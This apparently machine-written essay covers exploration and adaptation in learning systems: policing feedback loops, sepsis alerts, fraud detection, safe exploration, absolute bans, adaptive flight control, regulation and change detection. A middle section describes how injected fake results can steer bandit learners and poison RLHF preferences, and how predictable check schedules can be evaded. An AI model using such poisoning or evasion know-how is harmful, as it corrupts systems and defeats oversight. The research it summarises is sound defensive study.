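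Forgetting did not solve the problem. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, but an area without visits loses its old records and gains no new ones. Clearing B's record would help in the dispatcher's table, but it doesn't help here because the urn counts incidents instead of averaging them over visits, so an area that nobody patrols looks the same as one without crime.

Residents report crime whether or not the police visit, so their reports reduced the error, but they didn't remove it. Filtering the incidents that officers discovered did work in the simulations. If 90% of patrols go to A, the filter discards 90% of the incidents they find there and only 10% of those they find in B. Ensign and colleagues also tested this filter in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. With the filter, its predictions were still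 noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares.

All these results come from a mathematical model and simulations that assume officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Crime rates in the model never change, so the results do not yet show rigid behaviour. They arise because the system explores less as its record becomes more lopsided, which would also make it likely to miss a later rise in crime in the neglected area.

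### A sepsis model during the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2020, COVID-19 abruptly changed who was in hospital, but the model stayed the same.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

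At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Across all 24 hospitals, alerts had stayed close to their usual level for the first two weeks, so Michigan acted soon after the rise began. The model's policy did not change, but people noticed the problem and could switch the model off.

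It is less clear that the model had become worse, because Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. But even a correct alert can be a burden when staff are short. Many hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, whereas COVID-19 is viral.

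This problem was also unusually easy to notice because it produced more alerts. If the model had instead missed a new kind of patient, it would have produced fewer alerts, and the nurses would have had less reason to complain. Staff don't always respond to alerts, either. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, partly because of false alarms and their workload.

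*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Many of its alerts were still false, and its performance varied considerably between institutions. Hundreds of US hospitals use this version, so a change in patients that affected all of them at once would cause hundreds of times as much harm per step as it would in a single hospital.

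### What the logs leave out

Operators usually judge a system by its logs, which contain only the results of the options it chose. An outdated system can therefore seem to work well, like the dispatcher on route A.

Insurance fraud is a practical example, because insurers find out whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it, and they often investigate the claims their model rates as most suspicious. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied what such a model can learn. In their setting, the probability of fraud is g(x′θ), where x describes the claim, θ contains the weight the insurer has to learn for each characteristic, and g converts the weighted sum into a probability.

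They prove that the insurer can update its beliefs about θ with the usual formula, as if it had picked claims at random, as long as its choices depend only on past results. The calculation is correct, but the data may not contain what the insurer needs to know. Its average estimate of θ also eventually settles under any selection rule, but not necessarily at the true value, so an operator can't conclude that stable estimates are right.

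Revelas and colleagues propose picking claims to investigate at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. In their simulations, this rule appeared to learn the true weights, while always investigating the most suspicious claims could fail to. They have not proved when each rule succeeds, and the true weights in their model never change.

The difference between the two rules matters more if fraud rates change. Suppose an insurer receives equal numbers of two types of claim, with predicted fraud rates of 20% and 2%, and can investigate 1,100 claims a year. If it investigates only the first type, one investigation in five finds fraud, even if the rate in the second type rises to 30%. Under the proportional rule, which divides investigations according to the predicted rates, about 100 would go to the second type. They would find about 30 frauds instead of the expected 2,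 so the insurer would notice the change within a year.

Statistical corrections can recover some of the information missing from a log. Li and colleagues weighted each interviewed applicant by the inverse of the probability that recruiters would interview someone similar. If recruiters interview one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each one interviewed counts as ten. This works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of an interview and the records include everything relevant that recruiters knew. Ensign and colleagues' filter relies on the same principle and also needs occasional visits to the neglected area.

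The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were more lenient than others, so similar applicants received different decisions. Li and colleagues used these differences to check their estimates. If the algorithm without exploration had chosen every interviewee, later records would have contained much less of this variation, and a researcher would have found it harder to discover what the algorithm was missing.

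The results for the chosen option can also mislead. The Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 63% when evaluated on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Part of its apparent success came from data showing that staff were already worried.

### Opponents who exploit what a system rarely checks

An opponent can deliberately change the options that a system neglects, whereas the changes discussed so far affected those options only by chance. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes natural drift, in which honest customers change their habits, from adversarial drift, in which fraudsters adapt to the detection system. If fraudsters learn that an insurer never investigates a certain type of claim, they have a reason to submit more of that type.

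A fixed pattern of checks is easy to exploit. Suppose customs officers open every hundredth parcel. A smuggler who knows the pattern can safely use the other 99. If the officers instead open each parcel with a probability of 1%, their average workload stays the same, but no parcel is certain to get through. A smuggler who sends 100 illegal parcels has a 63% chance of losing at least one. But because checks are so rare, a smuggler who cares only about average profit will keep going unless the loss from being caught is more than 99 times the gain from a successful parcel.

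Exploration schedules have the same weakness. An opponent who knows when the dispatcher's test phase ends can wait until then to change a route, as in Mendelson and Tadmor's example. The rewards in that example do not depend on the learner's random choices, so the opponent would need to know the learning rule but would not have to watch the system at work.

An opponent may also corrupt the system's record of the options without changing the options themselves. Researchers have studied such attacks on bandit algorithms since at least 2018. In most early studies, the attacker could alter any reward before the learner saw it. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic. On a restaurant app, for example, an attacker can't rewrite the reviews of thousands of real customers but can add some fake ones.

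Zeng and colleagues prove that a limited number of fake results can steer a learner to the attacker's preferred option on almost every step, even if that option is the worst. The fake results' share of all the data shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. The attack deliberately produces the hot stove effect, because once the other options look bad enough, the learner's exploration rule keeps it away from them. In UCB, the time until the next trial of such an option increases exponentially with the number of results on record.

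The result also covers Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. But it can't hold for an ε-greedy learner with a constant exploration rate, because its random trials never become rarer and keep producing genuine results that the attacker has to outweigh.

Later papers study other kinds of attack. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) examines learners that start from a log of past decisions, which an attacker may already have corrupted. In *Learning to Attack* (2026), the attacker uses a bandit algorithm to decide how to manipulate the information the learner receives about each situation. In tests on real datasets, stronger defences did not stop the attacks, but the more effective attacks became less conspicuous and more carefully timed.

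These studies rely on proofs and on experiments with synthetic or recorded data, so they show what is possible rather than how often it happens. Most research on attacks against bandits also assumes that the true rewards stay constant, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out, so it is unclear how well an operator could tell an attack from a real change. If a neglected route suddenly looks good, a dispatcher that responds quickly will switch to it sooner, whether the improvement is real or fake.

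## The safety case for restricting exploration

Exploration helps a system adapt sooner, but a trial can do serious harm. Suppose route D crosses a weak bridge, and each crossing has a 1% chance of killing the driver. With ε = 0.1, the dispatcher picks D at random about once in 50 steps, or 200 times in 10,000 steps. The chance of at least one death is then 87%. A death doesn't make the next random trip on D any less likely, because random picks ignore the dispatcher's estimates. The benefit of exploring is an extra 1/2 per trip if route B improves.

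### Trials that cannot be undone

Amodei and colleagues call the problem of avoiding harmful exploratory moves "safe exploration". A bad move in a video game loses some points, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground, and an industrial controller may cause serious damage. Neither the ε-greedy rule nor any method that rates unfamiliar options optimistically is designed to avoid such moves. More systematic exploration can be worse, because a system that follows a bad plan for many steps may do more damage than one that makes isolated random moves.

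García and Fernández (2014) point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that a system that starts without any knowledge has to enter a harmful state before it can label it as harmful. If the harm is rare, the system learns little even from many trials. To be 95% confident that the risk per crossing is below p, the dispatcher needs about 3/p crossings without an accident. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, that is 3,000 crossings. If the true risk is exactly 1 in 1,000, an average of three drivers will die over that many crossings.

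A system often doesn't need to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. Amodei and colleagues give the example of learning about tigers, where it takes very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. Designers can also program a system to avoid known dangers, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For a system that runs a power grid, there may be too many possible failures to list.

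Amodei and colleagues therefore describe six more general approaches. The last column of the table adds an explanation of how a change in conditions could undermine each one.

| Approach | How it limits harm | What a change can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive goals | The system gives extra weight to the worst outcomes | Its estimates of the worst outcomes become outdated |
| Demonstrations | The system starts from expert behaviour and stays close to it | The experts' methods no longer suit the conditions |
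| Simulation | The system makes its mistakes in a simulator | The simulator still describes the old conditions |
| Bounded exploration | The system explores only where it can recover from any mistake | Some of these places stop being safe |
| Trusted policy | The system tries only what a trusted policy could recover from | The trusted policy can no longer recover |
| Human oversight | The system asks a person before it takes a risk | The system does not recognise a new risk and doesn't ask |

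García and Fernández combine two of these approaches. Their learner starts by copying a safe but mediocre policy and adds small random variations to it. When it reaches an unfamiliar situation, it returns control to the original policy. The size of the variations sets the level of risk. A robot near a cliff never falls off if there are no variations, but it also never finds a better path. Larger variations help it find more new paths but make damage more likely.

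Their method treats every familiar state as safe, but a change in conditions can make a familiar state dangerous. If a flood weakens a bridge that the dispatcher uses every day, a check for unfamiliar situations will not detect the danger.

### What an absolute ban costs

An absolute ban forbids an act however much value it might produce. Such bans would lose a lot of value if a system needed the forbidden acts to do well. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that banning extremely harmful acts loses very little, because these acts are extremely unlikely to be the best choice and there is therefore little value in learning about them. If an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a good reason.

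Bans also protect a system from bad data. Barrington gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist language from its users. Zeng and colleagues' attack on bandit algorithms similarly feeds the learner fake results. A system that adapts quickly may also pick up a harmful habit quickly, unless a ban that it cannot unlearn prevents it.

The argument about cost can be written as an inequality. Let q be the probability that the banned option is now safe and better than the alternatives, G the total gain from finding this out, p the risk of disaster in one trial if the option is still dangerous, and L the size of the disaster. Even if one trial settled the question, it would be worth making only if

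qG > (1 − q)pL.

For killing millions of people, q is practically zero and L is enormous, and no ordinary change in the world affects either of them.

A closed bridge is different, because someone may repair it. If the chance of a repair is 1% per month, q rises from 1% after one month to 45% after five years. Barrington's premise was true on the day of the ban but has since become false.

This does not mean the dispatcher should send a van to find out. There is still a 55% chance that the bridge is weak, so the trip has a 0.55% chance of killing the driver. A safe crossing would raise the probability of a repair by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because 99 out of 100 crossings of the unrepaired bridge are safe too. An engineer could settle the question without sending a van. A ban on an act whose danger changes over time needs regular review, but the case against letting the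 system experiment remains strong.

The wording of a ban also matters. Operators often ban specific actions, such as "do not use route D". Barrington's formal model instead bans violations of a duty, such as the duty not to kill. To account for risk, the system calculates the expected violation for each act and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number. It picks the act with the smallest rounded violation and uses ordinary value only to break ties.

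Suppose the dispatcher rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.01. If the bridge on route D carries a 1% risk, it counts as 0.01, so the dispatcher avoids it as long as another route counts as 0. If an inspection lowers the estimated risk to 0.4%, the bridge counts as 0 and the dispatcher may use it again. If a flood raises the risk on route A above 0.5%, the dispatcher stops using that route, even though nobody has banned it. And if a wildfire raises the risk on every other route to 30%, the dispatcher takes the bridge at a 1% risk, whereas under a fixed ban on route D it would have to send the van through the fire.

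Rounding small risks down to zero ignores how they add up over repeated exploration. A trip with a 0.4% risk of killing someone counts as harmless, but 200 such trips have a 55% chance of killing someone. Barrington notices this problem for any series of small risks and suggests rounding more finely once a system has taken some. Under that rule, a system that keeps making risky trials eventually has to stop, and from then on it can miss changes. The rule also depends on accurate risk estimates, and designers have to define the duty without loopholes. Barrington's case is theoretical and does not show how to train a system to follow such a rule reliably.

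### An agent that tries everything

A mathematical result suggests that better exploration methods cannot remove this conflict entirely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that eventually perform as well as possible in every environment a computer could simulate, including environments that change over time and environments with traps, which an agent cannot escape. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that a system can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

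An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the difference between the value of its policy and the value of the best policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. Value is expected future reward, scaled from 0 to 1, with distant rewards counting less. Both policies are compared from the agent's current position, so a robot at the bottom of a ravine counts as optimal if nothing it could do would get it out.

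Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, such an agent either makes the event happen or permanently loses access to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. The theorem requires the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum.

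The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only a limited number of times, say five, although the situation for it keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the agent carries out the plan a sixth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it never makes the sixth attempt in either. In the second environment it keeps missing the maximum reward, so it isn't optimal there. This contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in every environment.
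4. The agent must therefore carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is at most 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The second environment is an extreme version of the dispatcher's problem with route B. Garivier and Moulines used a similar pair of worlds for their lower bound. Cohen and colleagues show that if an agent must never miss an improvement in any possible world, it has to keep trying everything, including the plans that could destroy it.

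They also prove a weaker version for agents that become optimal only on average over time. These agents can neglect increasingly rare situations, but they still try every plan infinitely often in situations that make up a lasting share of their experience.

The theorem is narrower in practice than its title suggests. It gives no time limit, so a system that runs for a few years may well survive. It applies only to agents that rule out no computable environment in advance, a far stronger requirement than anyone would impose on a dispatcher. Incapacitation can also be harmless in a simple system. If the operator blocks route D, the dispatcher can never again send a van over the weak bridge, which is what the operator wants. Cohen and colleagues are thinking of much more capable agents, for which losing every means of self-destruction would be a severe restriction. Denying a person pens because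 they could be used as weapons, for example, would also make it harder for that person to write.

An agent that refuses a deadly trial is not rigid, since the harm would be unacceptable. An agent can also be right to stop exploring permanently when nothing dangerous is involved. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, similar to the choice between routes A and B, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes that the second action has a 50% chance of never improving, and that an early improvement is much more likely than a late one. It values a reward 10% less for each step it has to wait.

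At the first step, testing the second action is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But after a failed test at step 100, the agent assigns only a 1 in 103 chance to an improvement at any later step. Another test is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action, so the agent never tests again.

This conclusion depends on the belief that improvements become less and less likely. If the second action had the same small chance of improving at every step, the probability that it had already improved would keep growing while the agent avoided it, and testing it would eventually be worthwhile again.

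Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest goal. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who could be a person, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, but this guarantees little if the mentor performs poorly. The mentor must also be trusted not to cause a disaster. If the mentor never drives on route B, Mentee may not discover that B has improved.

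### The X-15 accident

Aircraft engineers faced the risks of self-adjusting systems decades before modern machine learning. The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

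The MH-96, the X-15's adaptive flight controller, adjusted its own gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error. The gain has to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain in dense air makes the aircraft overcorrect and swing back and forth. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. The controller was in effect exploring throughout the flight, because it located the limit of safe operation by going right up to it.

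This worked well on most flights. The aircraft responded to the pilot nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers did not need to know its aerodynamics precisely in advance. The greatest improvement came during re-entry, when conditions varied most. But NASA found that the pilot's commands and stray signals could reduce the gain at the wrong moment. At other times the gain rose above the critical level, and the aircraft's movements grew instead of dying out.

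*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the last flight. One minute after launch, sparks from the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The pilot reported warning lights and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, but ground control told him he was on course and looking good. About four minutes after launch, he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later, upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

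Barshi and colleagues conclude that the structural loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate at or near maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues also name several other causes: managers had not required environmental tests of the probe, the pilot had a very high workload, and he apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also attribute the loss to a combination of electrical, flight control and instrument failures.

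A single accident with so many causes is weak evidence of how dangerous adaptive controllers are in general. It better supports the claim that people find it hard to vouch for a system that changes itself. NASA reports that pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed, partly because the MH-96 compensated for the failures. NASA counts this as evidence of reliability, but it also means that adaptation can hide a fault from the people who must judge whether the system is safe.

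The accident also fits the opposite concern, that the controller adapted too slowly. The aircraft was falling from thin air into dense air, so the controller had to lower its gain. The oscillations suggest that the gain was still too high.

Engineers kept working on adaptive control. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the behaviour of the MH-96 in a detailed simulation and used the lessons to propose an adaptive design with a mathematical proof of correctness.

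### When a controller learns from too little information

Some adaptive controllers fail for the opposite reason, because they explore too little. Take a drone whose tilt grows by 20% per step unless its controller corrects it. The controller doesn't know this figure and has to estimate it. If the tilt is x and the controller's estimate of the growth factor is â, it applies a correction of −âx, and the next tilt is

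(1.2 − â)x.

The correct estimate, â = 1.2, removes the tilt in one step. Any estimate between 0.2 and 2.2 makes the tilt shrink over time.

Once the drone is level, x is close to 0, so every value of â predicts nearly the same result and new data contain almost no information about the growth factor. If the controller discards old data and keeps updating, it learns mostly from sensor noise, and its estimate drifts without anyone noticing because the drone still flies well.

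Suppose the estimate drifts down to 0.1. Each tilt now grows by 10% per step, so a barely visible wobble becomes a hundred times as large in about 48 steps. Control engineers call this a burst. The large movements provide plenty of information, so the controller soon corrects its estimate, unless the drone crashes first. The drone then levels out, and the drift can start over.

The drift stops if the controller's inputs are persistently exciting, meaning they never stop being informative. For the drone, this requires the sum of x² over every stretch of N steps to be at least some fixed positive number. With several unknown quantities, the inputs also have to vary in enough different ways to tell them apart. Engineers can ensure this by adding a small test signal that keeps the drone moving slightly, which is a form of exploration.

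The level drone is like a dispatcher that uses only route A, because good performance deprives both of the data they need to detect a change. But unlike the dispatcher's estimate for route B, which stays the same, the drone's estimate drifts. Switching off both learning and exploration would therefore be safer for the drone than switching off exploration alone. Anyone who restricts exploration should check what the system continues to learn from.

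Engineers can also freeze the estimate whenever the inputs are too weak. This prevents the drift, but a frozen controller may miss a real change. A third option is to allow only values of â between, say, 0.5 and 1.9. Every value in this range reduces the tilt by at least 30% per step, so drift can do little harm. But the range is safe only for the original drone. If a heavier load makes the tilt grow by 60% per step, an estimate of 0.5 makes the next tilt (1.6 − 0.5)x = 1.1x, and the drone becomes unstable.

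### Choosing only among options verified in advance

Limiting a system to settings that engineers have already checked is a common compromise between freezing it and letting it change freely. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, analyse this compromise in terms of the safety case. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Engineers have traditionally completed it before the system enters service, so if the system later changes itself, the argument may no longer apply.

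Diemert and Weber distinguish four kinds of adaptation by their effect on the safety case. Their example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller. The heater is dangerous if the outgoing water stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds.

| Kind of adaptation | What the heater may do | Why engineers can call it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Change its settings freely | An independent monitor shuts off the water and power if the water gets too hot |
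| Static assurance | Switch among ten fixed settings | Engineers have shown that each setting is safe in all permitted conditions |
| Constrained assurance | Switch to a setting made for special conditions, such as very cold, fast-flowing water | Engineers have shown that the setting is safe in those conditions, and the heater checks that they hold |
| Dynamic assurance | Create a new neural network to control the heating | The heater tests each new network in simulation and then monitors the results |

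Under static assurance, the heater can still learn which of the ten settings works best. A wrong choice may waste energy or heat the water too slowly, but it can't scald anyone. The set of options can even be infinite, such as a continuous range of values, as long as engineers have shown that every value is safe.

The same approach would resolve much of the dispatcher's conflict. If engineers have inspected routes A, B and C, the dispatcher can explore all three and will find an improvement in B. Each poor trip reduces the reward but endangers nobody. Only D remains off limits, because its bridge is weak.

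The approach cannot provide options that the engineers did not foresee, such as a new road. Each option also has to be safe in all permitted conditions, so the list leaves out options that are excellent in some conditions and dangerous in others, such as the heater's setting for very cold water.

Third, the world may change in a way the engineers did not allow for, as when a flood makes an inspected bridge unsafe. Diemert and Weber describe a delivery robot that recognises the edges of pavements. If the city paints some edges bright red, the robot may fail to detect them and drive into traffic. All of its settings may share this weakness, because the engineers tested them on unpainted edges.

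Constrained assurance relaxes the second limit but makes the third more important. The heater's cold-water setting is safe only while the water stays cold. Diemert and Weber require evidence that the heater can respond safely if the water warms, or that the water is very unlikely to warm. They also require each such adaptation to narrow the permitted conditions. Read literally, this rule would require a separate justification for returning to a more general setting in spring.

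Dynamic assurance is the most flexible kind of adaptation and the hardest to justify, because the heater's own tests may miss a danger. Diemert and Weber recommend tracking warning signs, such as how long the water stays close to 90 °C, and resetting the controller if these signs become too frequent. They have tested their scheme only on this imaginary heater, and say they would probably recommend the independent monitor for a real one.

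### How regulators treat systems that change

Regulators face a similar choice between locked systems and systems that keep learning. A locked medical device behaves in use as it did when the regulator reviewed it, but it can become outdated as patients and equipment change. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on this problem in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

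The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, an idea it introduced in a 2019 discussion paper. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The latest guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. a description of the planned modifications
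2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact.

The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The guidance covers the FDA's three main routes to market: premarket approval, 510(k) clearance and De Novo classification. It also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The cover of the December 2024 edition labels the recommendations as nonbinding.

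For example, a company that makes software for detecting strokes on brain scans might expect hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners, provided each new version passes a fixed accuracy test. The FDA would then review the procedure for deciding which versions may enter service, rather than having to verify every future version in advance, as static assurance would require.

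The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in many medical devices. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system must pass before it enters the market. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

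Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The patrol software that Ensign and colleagues studied had a loop of this kind. The article does not require exploration, but collecting data on neglected options is one way to weaken such a loop.

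These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Both sets of rules let a system change if its makers can describe the change beforehand. How well this works after a surprise depends on what they describe. A 2019 plan for a sepsis model would not have mentioned COVID-19, so a list of specific diseases would not have helped in 2020. The plan might still have covered the pandemic if it had allowed retraining whenever the mix of patients shifted, with a test on recent cases before each release.

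## What fast and safe adaptation requires

A plan approved in advance can allow a system to change, but somebody or something still has to detect that conditions have changed. The system then needs results from the options it has neglected, a way to stop old results from outweighing them, and a safe procedure for reopening options that an operator has closed. Methods exist for each of these tasks, but most have drawbacks even while conditions are stable, and the evidence for some is weaker than it first appears.

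### Noticing a change

A change detector is a statistical test that raises an alarm when recent results no longer fit earlier ones. One of the simplest is the Page–Hinkley test, which MORPHIN used. Suppose the dispatcher applies it to route B in the noisy version of the example, where B pays on 30% of trips and later improves to 70%:

1. Take B's old average, 0.3, as the baseline.
2. From each new result, subtract the baseline and an allowance of 0.2, which is half the size of the improvement the test should find.
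3. Add the remainder to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

The total rises by 0.5 after a rewarded trip and falls by 0.5 after an unrewarded one. Before the improvement, the total stays near zero because most trips are unrewarded. Afterwards, it rises by an average of 0.2 per trip. A random-walk calculation gives the average waits for different thresholds.

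| Threshold | New results needed after B improves | Results between false alarms if B stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 115 |
| 3 | 13 | 690 |
| 4 | 18 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 23 | 21,000 |
| 6 | 28 | 114,000 |

Raising the threshold by 1 adds five results to the delay and makes false alarms at least five times rarer. Even the longest delay is far shorter than the 185 trials Hoeffding's inequality required, because this test only has to detect a large rise, and a later check ranks A and B.

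The standard version of the test recalculates the baseline as results arrive. This is useful when nobody knows the old average, but a baseline calculated from only a few results can be wrong. If B's true average were 0.35 instead of 0.3, a threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm every 270 results instead of every 690.

The generalised likelihood-ratio test doesn't require designers to choose the size of change in advance. It splits an option's record at every possible point and calculates how much better two separate averages explain the results than a single one. For n results of 0 or 1 and a split after the first s, the score is

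s · kl(μ₁, μ) + (n − s) · kl(μ₂, μ),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages before and after the split, μ is the average of the whole record, and kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). The test raises an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* recommends ln(n^(3/2)/δ) in practice, where δ is the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm.

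Suppose B has 200 old results, 30% of them payments, and 50 new ones, 70% of them payments. Splitting the data between the old and new results gives a score of 2.8 + 10.5 = 13.3, just above the threshold of 12.9 for δ = 0.01, so the dispatcher needs about 50 new results to detect the change. However, the paper proves its limit on false alarms only for a much higher threshold, which would require more than 500 new results in this example. Its simulations suggest that such a high threshold is unnecessary, but a designer who uses the lower one loses the proven limit.

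This test also takes more computing time, since it reconsiders every split after each result. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) saved time by running it only every ten steps and considering every fifth split in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*.

Ordinary fluctuations can cause errors in both tests. If a route has good and bad weeks, a detector may treat every new week as a lasting change. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) studies options that move between good and bad states on their own. Its detector compares the two halves of a window of recent results, and the window has to be long enough to average over these movements.

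In their simulation, with three options and 100,000 steps, learners without a detector lost much more after each change than learners with one. But for changes of 0.6, the largest in the simulation, the proof behind the method requires a window of at least 130,000 results, more than the whole run could supply. The simulation therefore supports the method, but the proof's guarantee doesn't apply to the simulated conditions.

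### Trying neglected options

A detector can't notice a change in route B without new results from B. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* proposes Monitored UCB, which tries all K options in turn once every K/γ steps and otherwise follows UCB. For each option, it compares the sum of the latest w/2 results with the sum of the w/2 before them. If the sums differ by more than b for any option, it discards all records and starts again.

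For five routes, a million steps and a smallest change of 0.4, the paper's formulas give w ≈ 2,150 and b ≈ 180. After B improves, each new result adds 0.4 to the difference on average, so the alarm goes off after about 450 results. With γ = 0.05, B gets one scheduled trial every 100 steps, so the delay is about 45,000 steps. In return, the chance of any false alarm during a stable run is at most one in a million. The guarantee also assumes that changes are at least 215,000 steps apart.

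The paper tested Monitored UCB on click rates for six articles from Yahoo's front page, over 432,000 steps with eight changes. Monitored UCB lost about 60% less reward than discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB. This is weak evidence for change detection, because the detector can hardly ever have raised an alarm. Its window held 800 results and the alarm threshold b was about 108, so an alarm required the observed click rate to shift by about 0.27 between the two halves of the window. No click rate changed by even 0.1. The advantage probably came from the rest of the method.

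Monitored UCB needs to know the number of changes to set γ well. Huang and colleagues avoid this by letting the number of alarms stand in for the number of changes. Their method combines any standard bandit algorithm with any suitable detector and forces the learner to explore on a share of steps equal to

α_k = α₀ √(kK ln T / T),

where k is one more than the number of alarms so far and α₀ is a constant. After three alarms, the learner explores twice as much as at the start. This makes sense if past changes predict future ones, but false alarms also raise the rate, and it never comes down again.

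In simulations with five options, 100,000 steps and about ten changes, one combination of a change detector and a learner lost 972 on average, compared with 7,563 for UCB without a detector. With more than 3,000 changes, the combination detected only about 6% of them and lost 13,247, compared with 17,044 for UCB. These results are good evidence that detecting changes and restarting helps when changes are far enough apart.

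The evidence for forced exploration is weaker. Huang and colleagues compared α₀ = 0.05 with no forced exploration over 10 million steps and about 126 changes. The average loss was 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it, with standard deviations of 3,531 and 6,533 over 20 runs. The difference is smaller than its standard error, and both versions detected about 121 changes. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that forced exploration helps in long runs.

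The experiment could hardly have shown a large effect, because the formula gave each option only about two forced trials between changes at the start of the run and about 25 at the end. Garivier and Moulines's lower bound is still a strong theoretical reason for forced trials, and one comparison in Huang and colleagues' study fits that reasoning. kl-UCB is a refined version of UCB that does better in stable conditions, but without a detector it lost more than UCB, probably because UCB tries poor options more often.

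*Diminishing Exploration* reduces forced exploration as time passes since the last alarm. The learner tries all K options in a row at increasingly distant moments. If one round of trials starts u steps after the last alarm, the next starts at about

(√u + K/(2α))²,

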